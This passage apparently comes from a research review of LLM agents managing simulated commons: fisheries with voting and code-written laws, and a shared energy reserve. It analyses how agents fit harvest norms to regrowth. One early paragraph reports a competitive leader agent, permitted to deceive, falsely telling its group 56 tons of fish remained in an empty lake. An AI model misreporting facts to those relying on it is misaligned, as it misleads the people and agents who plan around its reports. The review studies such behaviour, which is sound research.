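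In three-agent fisheries, agents told they had positive relations scored clearly better than those told they had negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. The score gives most weight to survival and avoiding overuse. Results were mixed when compared with saying nothing about relations, and even telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases.

In the same study, agents debated exam questions, so the researchers could check their answers. Of the questions that one team of three models initially disagreed about, the team reached consensus on 34% when the prompt described the models as resistant to each other's influence, and on 77% when it described them as open to influence. But the share of agreements that were correct fell from 67% to 58%, and the team ended up unanimously wrong on 32% of the disputed questions, up from 11%.

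A leader can mislead a fishing group in the same way. In one of Faulkner and colleagues' runs, the agents tried to catch 144 tons from a lake that held 100. Their competitive leader, who was allowed to deceive, doubled the 100 tons before subtracting the catch and announced that 56 tons remained. The lake was empty, so a group that trusted this report would have planned its next harvest around fish that weren't there.

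An honest leader who recommends five tons each in every lake out of habit would be harder to detect. Such a leader could win every election and keep most groups alive for six cycles, because five tons each is a reasonable catch when the growth factor averages 2 and the lake is full. The range of growth factors was the same in all 640 runs, so the survival figures cannot distinguish this leader from one who had worked out how much to leave in the water.

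## What happens when the resource regrows faster or slower

The most direct test of a fitted norm is to change only the growth rate and see whether the norm changes. Rehm lowered the lake's capacity but let the fish keep doubling. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, varied the growth rate between runs in a fishing village, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did the same with a shared energy reserve.

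In both studies, the resource did worse when it regrew more slowly. That would happen even if the agents behaved exactly the same, so evidence that they fitted their norm to the regrowth rate has to come from what they agreed on and how much they harvested.

### Ten villagers and two lakes

Gupta and colleagues simulate ten villagers fishing a lake that can hold 300 fish. The stock regrows logistically, at a rate of r = 0.6 in the fast version and r = 0.2 in the slow one. Each round, a villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. The catch equals this effort times a fixed fishing efficiency times the current stock. The villager eats a fixed amount and saves the rest.

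Unlike GovSim's agents, these villagers aren't told the payoffs or how today's fishing affects later catches, so they have to learn from what happens to them and to others. After fishing, a villager may punish another by reducing its savings. Each villager then looks at the others' efforts and savings, rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The villagers vote, and the program copies the winning policy word for word into everyone's next prompt.

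Every villager starts with one of 16 short norms. Eight are altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and eight are selfish, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". None contains a number, so any figure the group agrees on must come from the agents.

The researchers tested seven models in groups that began all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. They ran each combination of model, lake and starting mix ten times, for a total of 420 runs. A run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the stock fell to a set minimum or any villager starved.

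### How much less to fish on the slow lake

On both lakes, the villagers get the maximum sustainable yield, here 75r fish a round, by leaving 150 fish in the water. As a share of the stock they find, this is

75r / (150 + 75r) = r / (2 + r).

| | Fast lake (r = 0.6) | Slow lake (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after the harvest | 150 fish | 150 fish |
| Regrowth, and so the maximum sustainable yield | 45 fish | 15 fish |
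| Stock before the next harvest | 195 fish | 165 fish |
| Share of the stock to take | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Catch per villager | 4.5 fish | 1.5 fish |
| Share above which the lake eventually runs out | 37.5% | 16.7% |

A given effort always takes the same share of the stock, so the shares translate directly into effort. A norm fitted to the slow lake should set effort at 9.1/23.1, or about 0.39, of the effort on the fast one. The paper doesn't report the fishing efficiency, so readers can't calculate the right effort for either lake from it, but the efficiency is the same on both and cancels out of the ratio.

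The last row of the table comes from a nearly empty lake, where the remaining stock grows by a factor of 1 + r each round. If the villagers take more than r/(1 + r) of the stock, that growth can't replace what they took. If they used the fast lake's best effort on the slow lake, they would take 23% of the stock every round, well above the 16.7% limit. Starting from a full lake, they would catch 69 fish in the first round but only 14 by the twelfth, and the catch would keep shrinking. Unlike a fixed quota, a fixed effort adjusts to the stock, but it doesn't adjust to the growth rate, so the villagers would have to notice when that rate differs.

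Gupta and colleagues also ran the village with simple rule-following programs in place of language models. Altruistic programs, with efforts between 0.2 and 0.5, did better on the slow lake, while selfish ones, with efforts between 0.7 and 1, did better on the fast lake because they were less likely to starve. The midpoints of those ranges are 0.35 and 0.85, a ratio of 0.41. The closeness to 0.39 is a coincidence, but the ratio confirms that quite different behavior works better on each lake.

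### Survival with each model

On the fast lake, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than groups of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever norms they started with. Groups of smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, and some of their altruistic groups starved because they fished too little.

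These differences nearly disappeared in the slow lake. Groups of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started altruistic, while the smaller models' groups collapsed early regardless of how they started. Gupta and colleagues point out only one pair of models that differed significantly there, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o.

The researchers ran an analysis of variance for each lake, which estimates how much of the variation in survival time each factor explains:

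| Factor | Fast lake | Slow lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 28% (p < 0.001) | 6% (p = 0.031) |
| Starting mix of norms | 2% (p = 0.030) | 2% (p = 0.106) |
| Combination of the two | 4% (p = 0.449) | 11% (p = 0.012) |

The two lakes are analyzed separately, so neither analysis includes growth rate as a factor. The statistics show that models differ on a given lake, but not whether any model changed its behavior between lakes.

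DeepSeek-R1's lead on the fast lake therefore doesn't show that it adapts better to regrowth. It may have adapted on both lakes but been unable to survive on the slow one. At the maximum sustainable yield, the slow lake supplies only 1.5 fish per villager per round. Even if the ten villagers started with a full lake and caught the last fish in round 50, they could average no more than about 2.1 fish each per round. The paper gives no figure for how much a villager eats. If each villager needs more than about 2.1 fish per round and starts without savings, no norm could have kept all ten alive for 50 rounds.

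Some details suggest that the slow lake left villagers, at best, a very small margin for survival. The rule-following programs usually began with personal limits of 2 to 8 fish, all above the sustainable catch of 1.5. Stronger punishment generally helped them when r was between 0.25 and 0.75, and the slow lake's 0.2 is just below that range. The listed penalty for being punished is 10, equal to nearly seven rounds of a villager's sustainable catch on the slow lake. If the language model runs used the same penalty, one punishment could have starved a villager and ended the run.

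### Voting without imitation

To find out what kept the villages going, the researchers removed the vote, the information that let villagers imitate successful neighbors, or both. They tested these changes with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on both lakes.

| Set-up | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 27.1 rounds |
| Voting and imitation | About 23 rounds |
| Imitation only | 17.6 rounds |
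| Neither | 16.2 rounds |

The figure of 23 rounds is inferred from the paper's printed average of 20.98 rounds, assuming that average covers equal numbers of runs in all four set-ups, as the reported degrees of freedom suggest. If so, villages did best when they could vote but couldn't imitate. A villager who copies the richest neighbor may be copying whoever is overfishing, and Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for groups that started selfish.

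Those selfish groups lasted an average of 38.2 rounds with voting only, which leaves an average of about 21.5 for the mixed and altruistic groups. Since selfish villagers presumably fish harder, hunger from fishing too little may have ended many of the mixed and altruistic runs. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With voting only, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, barely more than the average village with neither procedure, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3. These figures combine the two lakes, so they can't show whether voting helped a group find the right fishing effort for its own lake.

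How much villagers agreed with one another also varied with the developer of their model. The researchers turned each final norm into a vector, a list of numbers, and measured how similar the vectors were within a village. Llama villagers agreed least. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o-mini agreed most, and those on GPT-4o were fairly close to the GPT-4o-mini villagers. Whether villagers started out altruistic or selfish affected agreement much less than the model did.

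This pattern suggests that training affects how readily agents settle on a common text, but it is weak evidence about the quality of that text. GPT-4o-mini's villagers were among the most united, yet the small models' villages collapsed early on the slow lake. Two norms could also be nearly identical in wording and differ only in whether they set effort at 0.6 or 0.9, which could decide whether the fish survive.

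### From full effort to 0.6

The best evidence about what the villagers learned is the text of the norms. Gupta and colleagues print one sequence each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, both from the fast lake:

| Round | DeepSeek-R1's effort norm | GPT-4o's effort norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties | 0.6 or lower |

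Both groups began by endorsing the highest effort the game allows and described it as good for the lake. In its norm, the DeepSeek-R1 group claimed that full effort would "ensure the lake remains at max capacity", but in a lake with logistic growth, any fishing holds the stock below capacity. The GPT-4o group wrote that full effort would keep the resource "sustainable".

The effort targets then fell, while the wording of the norms stayed much the same. DeepSeek-R1's villagers had cut their effort to 0.6 by round 10. By round 40 they had tried a slightly higher level, between 0.6 and 0.65, while watching the stock and asking villagers to pay part of their savings into a common pool to keep the weakest alive. They seem to have been learning from results. The paper says GPT-4o kept its effort targets "essentially unchanged", but the printed norms fall from 1.0 to 0.6, the same cut DeepSeek-R1's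 villagers made about 20 rounds earlier.

The delay may explain GPT-4o's low catches better than caution does. The researchers note that its groups settled at lower catches, relative to the maximum sustainable yield, and interpret this as reluctance to try greedier strategies. But in the printed example, GPT-4o's cap is above DeepSeek-R1's norm in rounds 10 and 20 and equal to it in round 30. If the villagers fished up to their cap, their catches may have been low because they had already depleted the lake. The example may be unusual, since it runs to round 50 and most GPT-4o groups on this lake ended near round 30.

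Whether 0.6 was the right effort for the fast lake depends on the fishing efficiency, which is unreported. If 0.6 was right, the right effort for the slow lake was about 0.24, and any constant effort above 0.43 would eventually have emptied it. A village that moved to about 0.24 would be very good evidence that agents fit their norm to the regrowth rate. If it settled on 0.6 again, that would be good evidence that they favor that number regardless of the regrowth rate. The paper doesn't report any norms from the slow lake, so this comparison isn't possible.

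The catches reported for the slow lake don't fill the gap. According to the efficiency graphs, smaller models' groups overfished it early and then ran out of fish. But efficiency is the catch divided by the maximum sustainable yield, which is three times as large on the fast lake, so villagers who caught the same amount in the first round on both lakes would score three times as high on the slow one.

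### An energy reserve that refills itself

*Draining the Energy Commons* comes closer to a controlled test because its main comparison changes only the growth rate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also published most of the numbers needed to check the result. Their four agents are households that produce and use electricity. Each has 7.25 kWh of spare power by day and needs 10 kWh at night, including 3 kWh of flexible demand that it can switch off. If every household stores all its spare power in its own battery, each is still 2.75 kWh short every night, and the group is 11 kWh short.

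A shared reserve can cover the difference. It holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and regrows logistically, like a fish stock. Heavy use gradually reduces its capacity. Each round, a household decides how much energy to store, contribute to the reserve and request at night, and how much demand to switch off. When the reserve can't meet all requests, households buy expensive backup power from the grid to cover the rest.

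The agents couldn't communicate, and their stated goal was to keep their own electricity running until the run ended. Runs lasted 24 rounds, though the agents weren't told this. Each run had four agents, all copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, and there were ten runs per model and condition.

The main outcome is the reserve gap, the average shortfall below half the reserve's current capacity, where regrowth is fastest. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below that level and would be 1 if it were always empty. The last column below applies the study's equations to households that store all their spare power and request their whole remaining need every night:

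| r | Peak regrowth | Group's need | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.733 | 11 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.667 | 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| 0.611 | 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |
| 0.900 | 13.5 kWh | 16.2 kWh | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.716 |

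The reserve held when peak regrowth covered the group's need and shrank when it didn't. At the slowest rate, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied it. The last row shows a separate check with fast regrowth and a higher need, and the reserve failed there too. The outcome therefore depends on how much the households need compared with how much can grow back, not on slow regrowth alone.

For each model, every run at r = 0.667 had a larger gap than every run at r = 0.733, which is the clearest separation possible with ten runs per condition. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten, so the probability of this separation by chance is about 5 in a million. But households following the fixed rule would produce the same separation without changing their behavior. The test therefore shows that the reserve changed with the growth rate, which the equations already guarantee, but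 not whether the agents changed their behavior.

Even in the condition where need equals peak regrowth, the reserve may have lasted only because the runs were short. Under the fixed rule, wear slowly lowers peak regrowth below 11 kWh. After 24 rounds the reserve is just above half its capacity and still falling, so a longer run would eventually empty it.

### Asking for what they needed

Over the first twelve rounds at the slowest rate, the groups requested an average of 1.21 times peak regrowth per round. This is close to their need of 1.2 times, but it doesn't show that the agents simply asked for what they needed, because the average combines three quite different figures: 1.04 for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.11 for Grok-4.3 and 1.48 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

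Under the fixed rule, the figure would be 1.11, because the batteries start partly charged and the group needs only 1 kWh from the reserve on the first night. Grok's figure is also 1.11, and its reserve gaps closely match the rule in all five conditions, including fast regrowth. As long as the reserve lasted, Grok's agents seem to have stored what they could and asked for the rest, whatever the growth rate.

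GPT's agents asked for less than that and kept the reserve going longer. To match peak regrowth after the first night, they would have had to ask for about 0.93, so they made part of the necessary cut. Gemini's agents asked for more than the fixed rule, which is possible only if they didn't store all their daytime power in their own batteries. They probably contributed the rest to the reserve and took it back at night. If so, they drained the reserve more slowly than the 1.48 figure suggests, which would explain why their gap was smaller than Grok's.

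A fitted norm would have required little sacrifice. At the slowest regrowth rate, each household needed to lower its nightly request from 2.75 to about 2.29 kWh by switching off 0.46 of its 3 kWh of flexible demand. Grok's agents did switch things off, but apparently only once the reserve was empty. From then on, the group was short by 11 kWh every night, which added up to about 107 kWh on average by the end of the run. It bought only 28 kWh of backup power in the whole run, so the households must have covered roughly three quarters of the shortage by reducing their own demand. These savings came too late to help the reserve, because an empty logistic stock doesn't regrow without new contributions.

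The tables include early requests only for the slowest rate. Comparing GPT's requests at r = 0.917 and r = 0.611 would show whether its agents asked for less because regrowth was slow or were equally moderate at both rates.

The prompt also made the regrowth hard to understand. It described the reserve as getting "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is true when the reserve is more than half full but wrong below that, where regrowth slows as the reserve empties. An agent that took this description literally could expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest. The prompt included a warning that heavy use lowers future capacity, but it left out the main harm from draining the reserve, which was the lost regrowth.

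Agents did see the expected inflow for the current round, which started at 9.17 kWh in the slowest condition. They also knew that four identical households shared the reserve, so they could have divided by four to get the sustainable request of 2.29 kWh. They couldn't watch the inflow fall from round to round, because they saw only the current state. The silent agents of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, knew the doubling rule and could see every earlier harvest. The energy study is thus a reasonable test of whether agents use a limit they can calculate with one division, but a poor one of whether they can learn how a resource regrows.

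### A planner and four households on their own

To find out whether the reserve could have lasted, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks. The social planner chooses the one policy for all four households that gives the best total service. Under open access, each household chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. A policy is three constant fractions that set how much a household contributes, requests and switches off. Each kWh of backup power counts as a loss of 1, and each kWh switched off as a loss of one half.

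Both calculations depend on a discount factor, the weight that each round gets relative to the one before. A loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as the same loss in the current round if the factor is 0.95, and about 35% as much if it is 0.90.

At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks keep the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions of the main comparison. The planner's result shows that the groups could have avoided depleting the reserve. Under open access, households that care only about themselves also preserve the reserve if they give the future enough weight, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the collapses. At 0.90, open access produces gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, close to Grok's. The other two models' gaps correspond to discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimizers, but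 they don't claim to have measured how the agents weigh the future.

The fixed rule also produces gaps of exactly 0.356 and 0.582. At 0.90, the best policy for an impatient household seems to be taking everything it needs. Grok's agents therefore look like impatient optimizers, but they look just as much like agents that fill their shortfall each night without optimizing.

The condition with fast regrowth and higher need somewhat separates the open-access benchmark from the fixed rule. There, the benchmark with a discount factor of 0.90 gives a gap of only 0.193, while the fixed rule gives 0.716 and Grok's agents scored 0.717. An even less patient household might match Grok in every condition, but only by following the fixed rule in all of them. The fixed rule is the simpler description because it needs no discount factor.

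Under the benchmark's weights, the fixed rule also did poorly within the 24 rounds. At the slowest regrowth rate, a group that kept the reserve at its most productive level would have lost a little over 20 points from switching off demand. Grok's groups lost nearly 70, counting backup power and the demand they must have switched off after the reserve ran out.

### What the three views predict

If successful agents calculate the limit, requests should fall as regrowth slows, and more reasoning should help. Grok's agents fail that test, although calculating the limit took a single division. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the slowest condition with the models set to reason more. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, and neither change was statistically significant. Extra reasoning can therefore bring a group much closer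 to a sustainable level, but it did so for only one of the three models. A fair defense of the calculation view is that the inaccurate description of regrowth might mislead a careful agent as easily as a careless one.

In the fishing village, the villagers didn't have the numbers for a calculation, so they did something closer to trial and error. This applies even to DeepSeek-R1, which fits the calculation view best because it is a reasoning model, cut its effort soonest and lasted longest on the lake where fish regrew faster. Trial and error can also produce a norm that fits the growth rate, perhaps a more robust one, since it doesn't depend on anyone stating that rate correctly.

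If agents repeat human conservation advice, they should be similarly cautious at every growth rate. The altruistic groups of small models that starved on the fast lake fit this prediction well, because they held back where the lake could have fed them. The published norms are harder to reconcile with it, since agents reciting advice about overfishing would be unlikely to begin with full effort. Nor does the advice explain why both groups later cut the number while keeping the same language. The energy study also provides little support. People write a great deal about saving electricity, but the agents drained the reserve despite a warning in the prompt, and Grok's agents seem to have started saving in earnest only when they had no choice.

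The households had no way to agree on a limit, and they got into trouble, as the procedural view predicts. But no comparison group could talk or vote, so there is no evidence that a procedure would have saved them, and Gemini improved without one. The village results support the view better, since groups that could vote lasted longer than groups that could neither talk nor vote. Still, voting didn't give the villagers a good norm at the start. Both printed sequences begin with a policy of full effort, which the villagers improved only after living with its consequences for some rounds.

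## What happens when the resource shrinks during the run

The previous experiments with villagers and households used one regrowth rate throughout, so a group could settle on a good norm once and keep it. If the lake gets smaller partway through, a catch that was safe in the first round can empty it a few rounds later. Rehm added this problem to the fishery in which each agent needs seven tons of fish per round, and also let the agents write their own laws.

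### Laws written as short programs

To propose a law, an agent writes a short Python program. A sandbox, which is a sealed copy of the game, runs the draft once on the current state of the lake. If the draft breaks the game's rules, the agent gets feedback and can repair it. Otherwise the five agents see a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and vote. A law that passes runs every round.

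Laws can cap each agent's catch, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or remove agents from the game. The game enforces these laws, whereas the elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery could only ask the other agents to respect a quota.

Rehm ran eight models five times each in three lakes, with and without law-making. The fish double every round in all three. One lake's capacity stays at 100 tons, another's falls to 65, and the third's falls to 56.

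Two details make the shrinking lakes harder to govern. The instructions for writing a law always give the capacity as 100 tons, even after it falls, although a law can look up the current figure. The game also raises any cap that would starve an agent, so no law can cap an agent's catch below seven tons minus the agent's savings.

### The right harvest in each lake

Because the fish double, the sustainable harvest from a full lake is half its capacity, or 50 tons at a capacity of 100, 32.5 at 65 and 28 at 56. Five agents need 35 tons every round, so the stable lake has 15 tons to spare, while the two smaller lakes fall 2.5 and 7 tons short. The quotas fitted to those lakes are 6.5 and 5.6 tons per agent, less than the 7 tons an agent needs to live.

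The next table shows what different rules would do in a full lake of each size:

| Rule for the group | Capacity 100 | Capacity 65 | Capacity 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tons each | 50 tons, every round | Empty in the second round | Empty in the second round |
| Seven tons each | 35 tons, every round | Empty in the fourth round | Empty in the third round |
| Always leave 50 tons | 50 tons, every round | 15 tons, every round | 6 tons, every round |
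| Take half the stock | 50 tons, every round | 32.5 tons, every round | 28 tons, every round |

The third rule was the best way to rebuild a lake whose stock doubles after one month of overfishing. Here it would leave the agents with too little fish even when the lake is full, because 50 tons is far more breeding stock than a small lake can use.

The rule "take half the stock" gives the right cap at every capacity. When the lake shrinks, the stock shrinks with it, and a law that recalculates the cap from the stock lowers it in the same round. With a fixed cap, someone has to notice the change, draft a new law and win a vote. In the 56-ton lake, a group taking seven tons each has only three rounds to do this.

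Fishery managers use rules that tie the catch to the size of the stock. The simulations in *Hierarchical stock assessment methods improve management performance in multi-species, data-limited fisheries* (2020) set each year's catch limit by multiplying a forecast of the stock by a constant rate. The limit can rise by at most 20% a year but fall by any amount, so a steep drop in the forecast cuts the catch just as steeply. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) warns that harvesting the maximum sustainable yield as a fixed target isn't optimal when the stock is above or below the level that produces that yield.

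Taking half the stock doesn't rebuild an overfished lake. Leaving half the current capacity does, but if a lake with a capacity of 56 tons holds 42 tons of fish, that rule would allow a catch of only 14 tons, enough for two agents.

### Why early restraint is a mistake

In the lake that falls to 65 tons, all five agents can survive the 12 rounds only if they save. Rehm describes the lake's capacity as falling from 100 tons to 85, then 70, then 65 in successive rounds. A group that takes half the stock each round would catch 50, 42.5 and 35 tons in the first three rounds and 32.5 tons in each of the other nine. The total is 420 tons, exactly what five agents need for 12 rounds.

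The first three harvests leave each agent with 4.5 tons of savings. After that, each agent catches 6.5 tons a round and eats half a ton from its savings, so the game would allow these caps.

So the appropriate response is to fish more than the group needs at first. A cautious group that takes only 35 of the first 100 tons leaves 65, which would grow to 130 if the lake had room. The lake can hold only 85, so the other 45 tons are lost. Fish in the agents' savings keep their value when the lake shrinks. General advice to leave more fish in the water would mislead a group here.

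Savings aren't enough in the smallest lake. If its capacity falls at a similar pace, taking half the stock yields about 380 tons over the 12 rounds. That is 40 tons short of what five agents need, but enough for four, who need 336. The group could remove a member early on or find food elsewhere.

### What law-making changed

Rehm's main measure is the share of runs that reach the end without anyone starving. A run still counts if the group has removed members by law.

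| Lake | Talk only | Talk and law-making |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Falls to 65 tons | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Falls to 56 tons | 0 of 40 (0%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The gain in the stable lake is large, but the evidence for it is moderate. The p-value is 0.035, or 0.211 after correcting for multiple tests. For matched runs of the same model, the uncorrected value corresponds to 12 pairs in which only the law-making group avoided starvation and three in which only the talking group did.

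Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most from laws. All five of its groups lost their lake when they could only talk, but with laws, four of five avoided starvation. An enforced cap is an obvious remedy for agents that exceed an agreed limit or never agree on one.

Laws made almost no difference in the shrinking lakes. All four successes in the lake that fell to 65 tons came from the two Qwen 3.5 models. These models also fish close to the limit in the stable lake, and doing the same in a shrinking lake would help them build up savings while it is still large. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 fishes just as close to the limit and had no success in the lake that fell to 65 tons, so heavy early fishing isn't enough.

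Sometimes starvation reduced the total harvest after the group had failed to do so. Mistral Large 3 groups without laws kept the lake that fell to 65 tons from collapsing in all five runs, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived to the end. The smaller lake could feed the remaining agents.

### A catch that stayed at seven tons

GPT-5.4 Mini is the clearest example of a norm working in one lake and failing in another. Its groups had a perfect record in the stable lake, where each agent took seven tons every round. In the lake that fell to 65 tons, every run lasted eight rounds, and the groups overfished in four of them. In the smallest lake, they lasted exactly seven rounds and overfished in three of those.

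Both patterns fit groups that kept taking seven tons each. If the first cut in capacity takes effect after the second harvest, one round later than in the schedule above, the stock in the lake whose capacity falls to 65 tons opens successive rounds at 100, 100, 85, 70, 65, 60, 50 and 30 tons, and the eighth harvest empties it. With the same timing, the stock in the smallest lake opens at 100, 100, 85, 70, 56, 42 and 14 tons.

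Letting these groups write laws didn't change how long they lasted in either lake. In the smallest lake, only extended reasoning changed how long they lasted; giving them a stocked treasury or letting a single agent enact the laws did not.

Without savings, each agent needed at least seven tons to live on, so by the fifth round they had no good options. Their mistake came earlier, when they could have caught ten tons each and saved three. This weakness did not show in the stable lake, where their record was perfect.

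### Fixed caps and caps tied to the lake

Catch caps were the most common kind of law, at 46.6% of proposals. This figure leaves out some caps, because laws that both capped catches and removed members were counted as removal laws. In the first version of the paper, which had one different model, Rehm counted each part of a law separately and found a cap in 86% of proposals. In the stable lake, the agents enacted 35% of the proposed caps, compared with 27% of all proposals. A group that needs a new cap whenever the lake shrinks will therefore often fail to enact one.

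Rehm sorts laws by what they do, not by how they calculate their numbers, so the share of caps that followed the falling capacity is unknown. The printed laws include fixed numbers, rules tied to the stock and rules tied to capacity. Rehm chose many of them to illustrate removal, so they aren't a representative sample, but they show what the agents understood.

A law written by a GPT-5.4 model with extended reasoning has the best calculation. It divides half the current stock by seven and allows that many members to stay, which means five members when the lake holds 70 tons, four at 56 tons and three at 42 tons. The agent had what it needed to set a harvest cap that changes with the stock, but it used the formula to limit the number of agents instead.

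A removal law written by Qwen 3.5 Flash divides the whole stock, rather than half of it, by seven. This counts every fish as available to eat, so the law removes nobody until the stock drops below 35 tons. If the stock were 34 tons, the law would keep four agents, who would eat 28 tons and leave six.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied a law to capacity, limiting membership to half the capacity divided by seven, which rounds down to four in both smaller lakes. But the law applies only when the stock is below 60% of capacity, and a lake that has shrunk still counts as full by that measure. If five agents take seven tons each from the 56-ton lake, the stock goes from 100% of capacity to 75% and then to 25%, or 14 tons. The four agents that the law would keep need 28 tons. The group that passed this law reached the last round without starvation, so savings or other laws must have helped.

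Another Sonnet law sets fixed thresholds, holding catches to the minimum when the lake has less than 20 tons with one agent left, 35 with two, or 50 with three. The limits help a depleted lake recover, but the agent proposed them so that the population of agents could grow again, which can't happen in the game. Like the conservation fund in GovSim, the law is based on an idea that sounds sensible but assumes a different kind of community from the one the agents live in.

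Tying a cap to the stock also doesn't guarantee a good cap. A law written by Qwen 3.5 122B caps each agent's catch at an equal share of the whole stock, which would let the group empty the lake. The law also removes any agent whose cap and savings total less than seven tons. It passed five to zero when every cap was seven tons, and two rounds later it removed four of the five agents.

The formula may explain this, because once a five-agent lake holds less than 35 tons, an equal share is less than seven and every agent without savings fails the test at the same time. The fifth agent probably stayed because the game requires at least one to remain. The law became stricter as the stock fell, without another vote, but it was far harsher than the lake's condition required. The run still counts as a success because the last agent reached the end and nobody starved.

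### Two ways through the smallest lake

Rehm then changed the conditions in the 56-ton lake. With extended reasoning switched on, 11 of 40 groups (27.5%) avoided starvation. With a treasury that already held fish, 11 of 40 did so as well, but mostly with different models:

| Model | Extended reasoning | Stocked treasury |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
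| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Reasoning helped mainly because groups passed laws that removed members. But the groups removed or lost more members than the lake required. Among the five models that succeeded this way, the lakes that lasted had about 2.3 agents left on average, though a full 56-ton lake can support four. This may be because the groups acted late, since a lake that is down to 28 tons can support only two.

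As in the energy study, extended reasoning didn't help every model. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups lasted 2.8 rounds with it and 10.4 without it.

With the treasury, all five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups kept all five agents alive. Their efficiency was 67.5%, which means they caught about 405 tons if efficiency is still measured against the stable lake's 600 tons. Five agents need 420 tons, so the treasury may have had to supply as little as 15.

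A treasury doesn't help the agents until they pass a law to share it out. In the paper's first version, 30 of 40 groups did so, and none of the other ten avoided starvation. Passing a law wasn't always enough. Mistral Small 4 agents enacted one that added fish to poor agents' savings without subtracting them from the treasury. The game forbids creating fish, so it would cancel the payment each time. The sandbox test didn't catch the error because no agent was poor when it ran, so the law made no payments.

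### Removal laws and the wording of the ballot

Agents often proposed removing members but seldom agreed to it. In the first version's runs without extended reasoning, groups passed eight of the 460 proposed laws that would have removed a member. With extended reasoning in the smallest lake, they passed 31 of 122, and the two GPT-5.4 models accounted for 22 of these.

The low figure combines all three lakes, which makes the groups look more stubborn than they were. Nobody had to leave the stable lake or the one that fell to 65 tons, so voting against removal there was reasonable.

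To isolate the vote, Rehm took a law from one run and had all eight models vote on versions of it outside the game. The models cast 8% of their votes in favor when the preview showed that the law would immediately remove a named agent, and 55% when the removal would happen only if the stock later fell to ten tons. Showing voters the program itself lowered approval to 4% and 35%, respectively.

A follow-up separated the two differences between these ballots:

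| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15% | 9% |
| Removal later | 55% | 33% |

Delay affected approval more than anonymity did. Naming the victim reduced approval mostly when the victim was the voter. For a delayed removal, approval fell from 54% to 15% when the voter was named, but only from 56% to 51% when someone else was.

A conditional law, one tied to the stock, needs no second vote when the lake shrinks, and agents are more willing to pass it while it harms nobody. But they risk passing something like the Qwen law, whose effect they see only once four members are gone.

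Groups can also sanction an offender without removing it. In another fishery with language model agents, *Restitution Over Deterrence* let groups vote by majority to return an offender's catch to the pool. When one agent was greedy, this made results 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families. Such a vote would help less in a lake of 56 tons, where the stock collapses even if every agent takes only what it needs.

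### Misunderstanding or refusal

Rehm traces much of the failure to the vote, since agents draft laws that could save the group and then reject them. But the vote can't explain the failures at the lake that fell to 65 tons, where 76 of 80 groups failed even though all five agents could have survived without removing anyone. They lacked a plan to catch more at the start, save it and then cut back. The agents may have understood how the lake was changing too late, or not at all. The instruction that gave the capacity as 100 tons can't have helped, because an agent that relied on it had no reason to expect a shortage.

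Refusal is a better explanation in the smallest lake, and a second set of ballots supports it. These ballots described a lake that holds 56 tons throughout, which is harsher than the one in the game. They stated that the lake could feed four agents but not five, so voters did not have to do the arithmetic. The proposed law removed one named agent. Without extended reasoning, the seven models that could use it cast 34 of 70 votes in favor, so about half the votes rejected a remedy even though the ballot had explained why it was needed. With extended reasoning, the same models cast 53 of 70 votes in favor.

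Short notes at the top of the ballot changed the votes substantially. When agents voted on their own removal in the smallest lake, 34% agreed without a note. A note telling them to put their own survival first lowered this to 2.5%, and one about duty to the community raised it to 91%. The second note also endorsed removal and promised a reward, so the increase can't be attributed to a sense of duty alone. Overall, a note requiring evidence of wrongdoing and a prior warning reduced approval by 15 percentage points, while a note saying the removed agent would not survive long reduced it by 9. The facts about the lake were the same each time, so the agents' understanding of the resource can't explain these differences.

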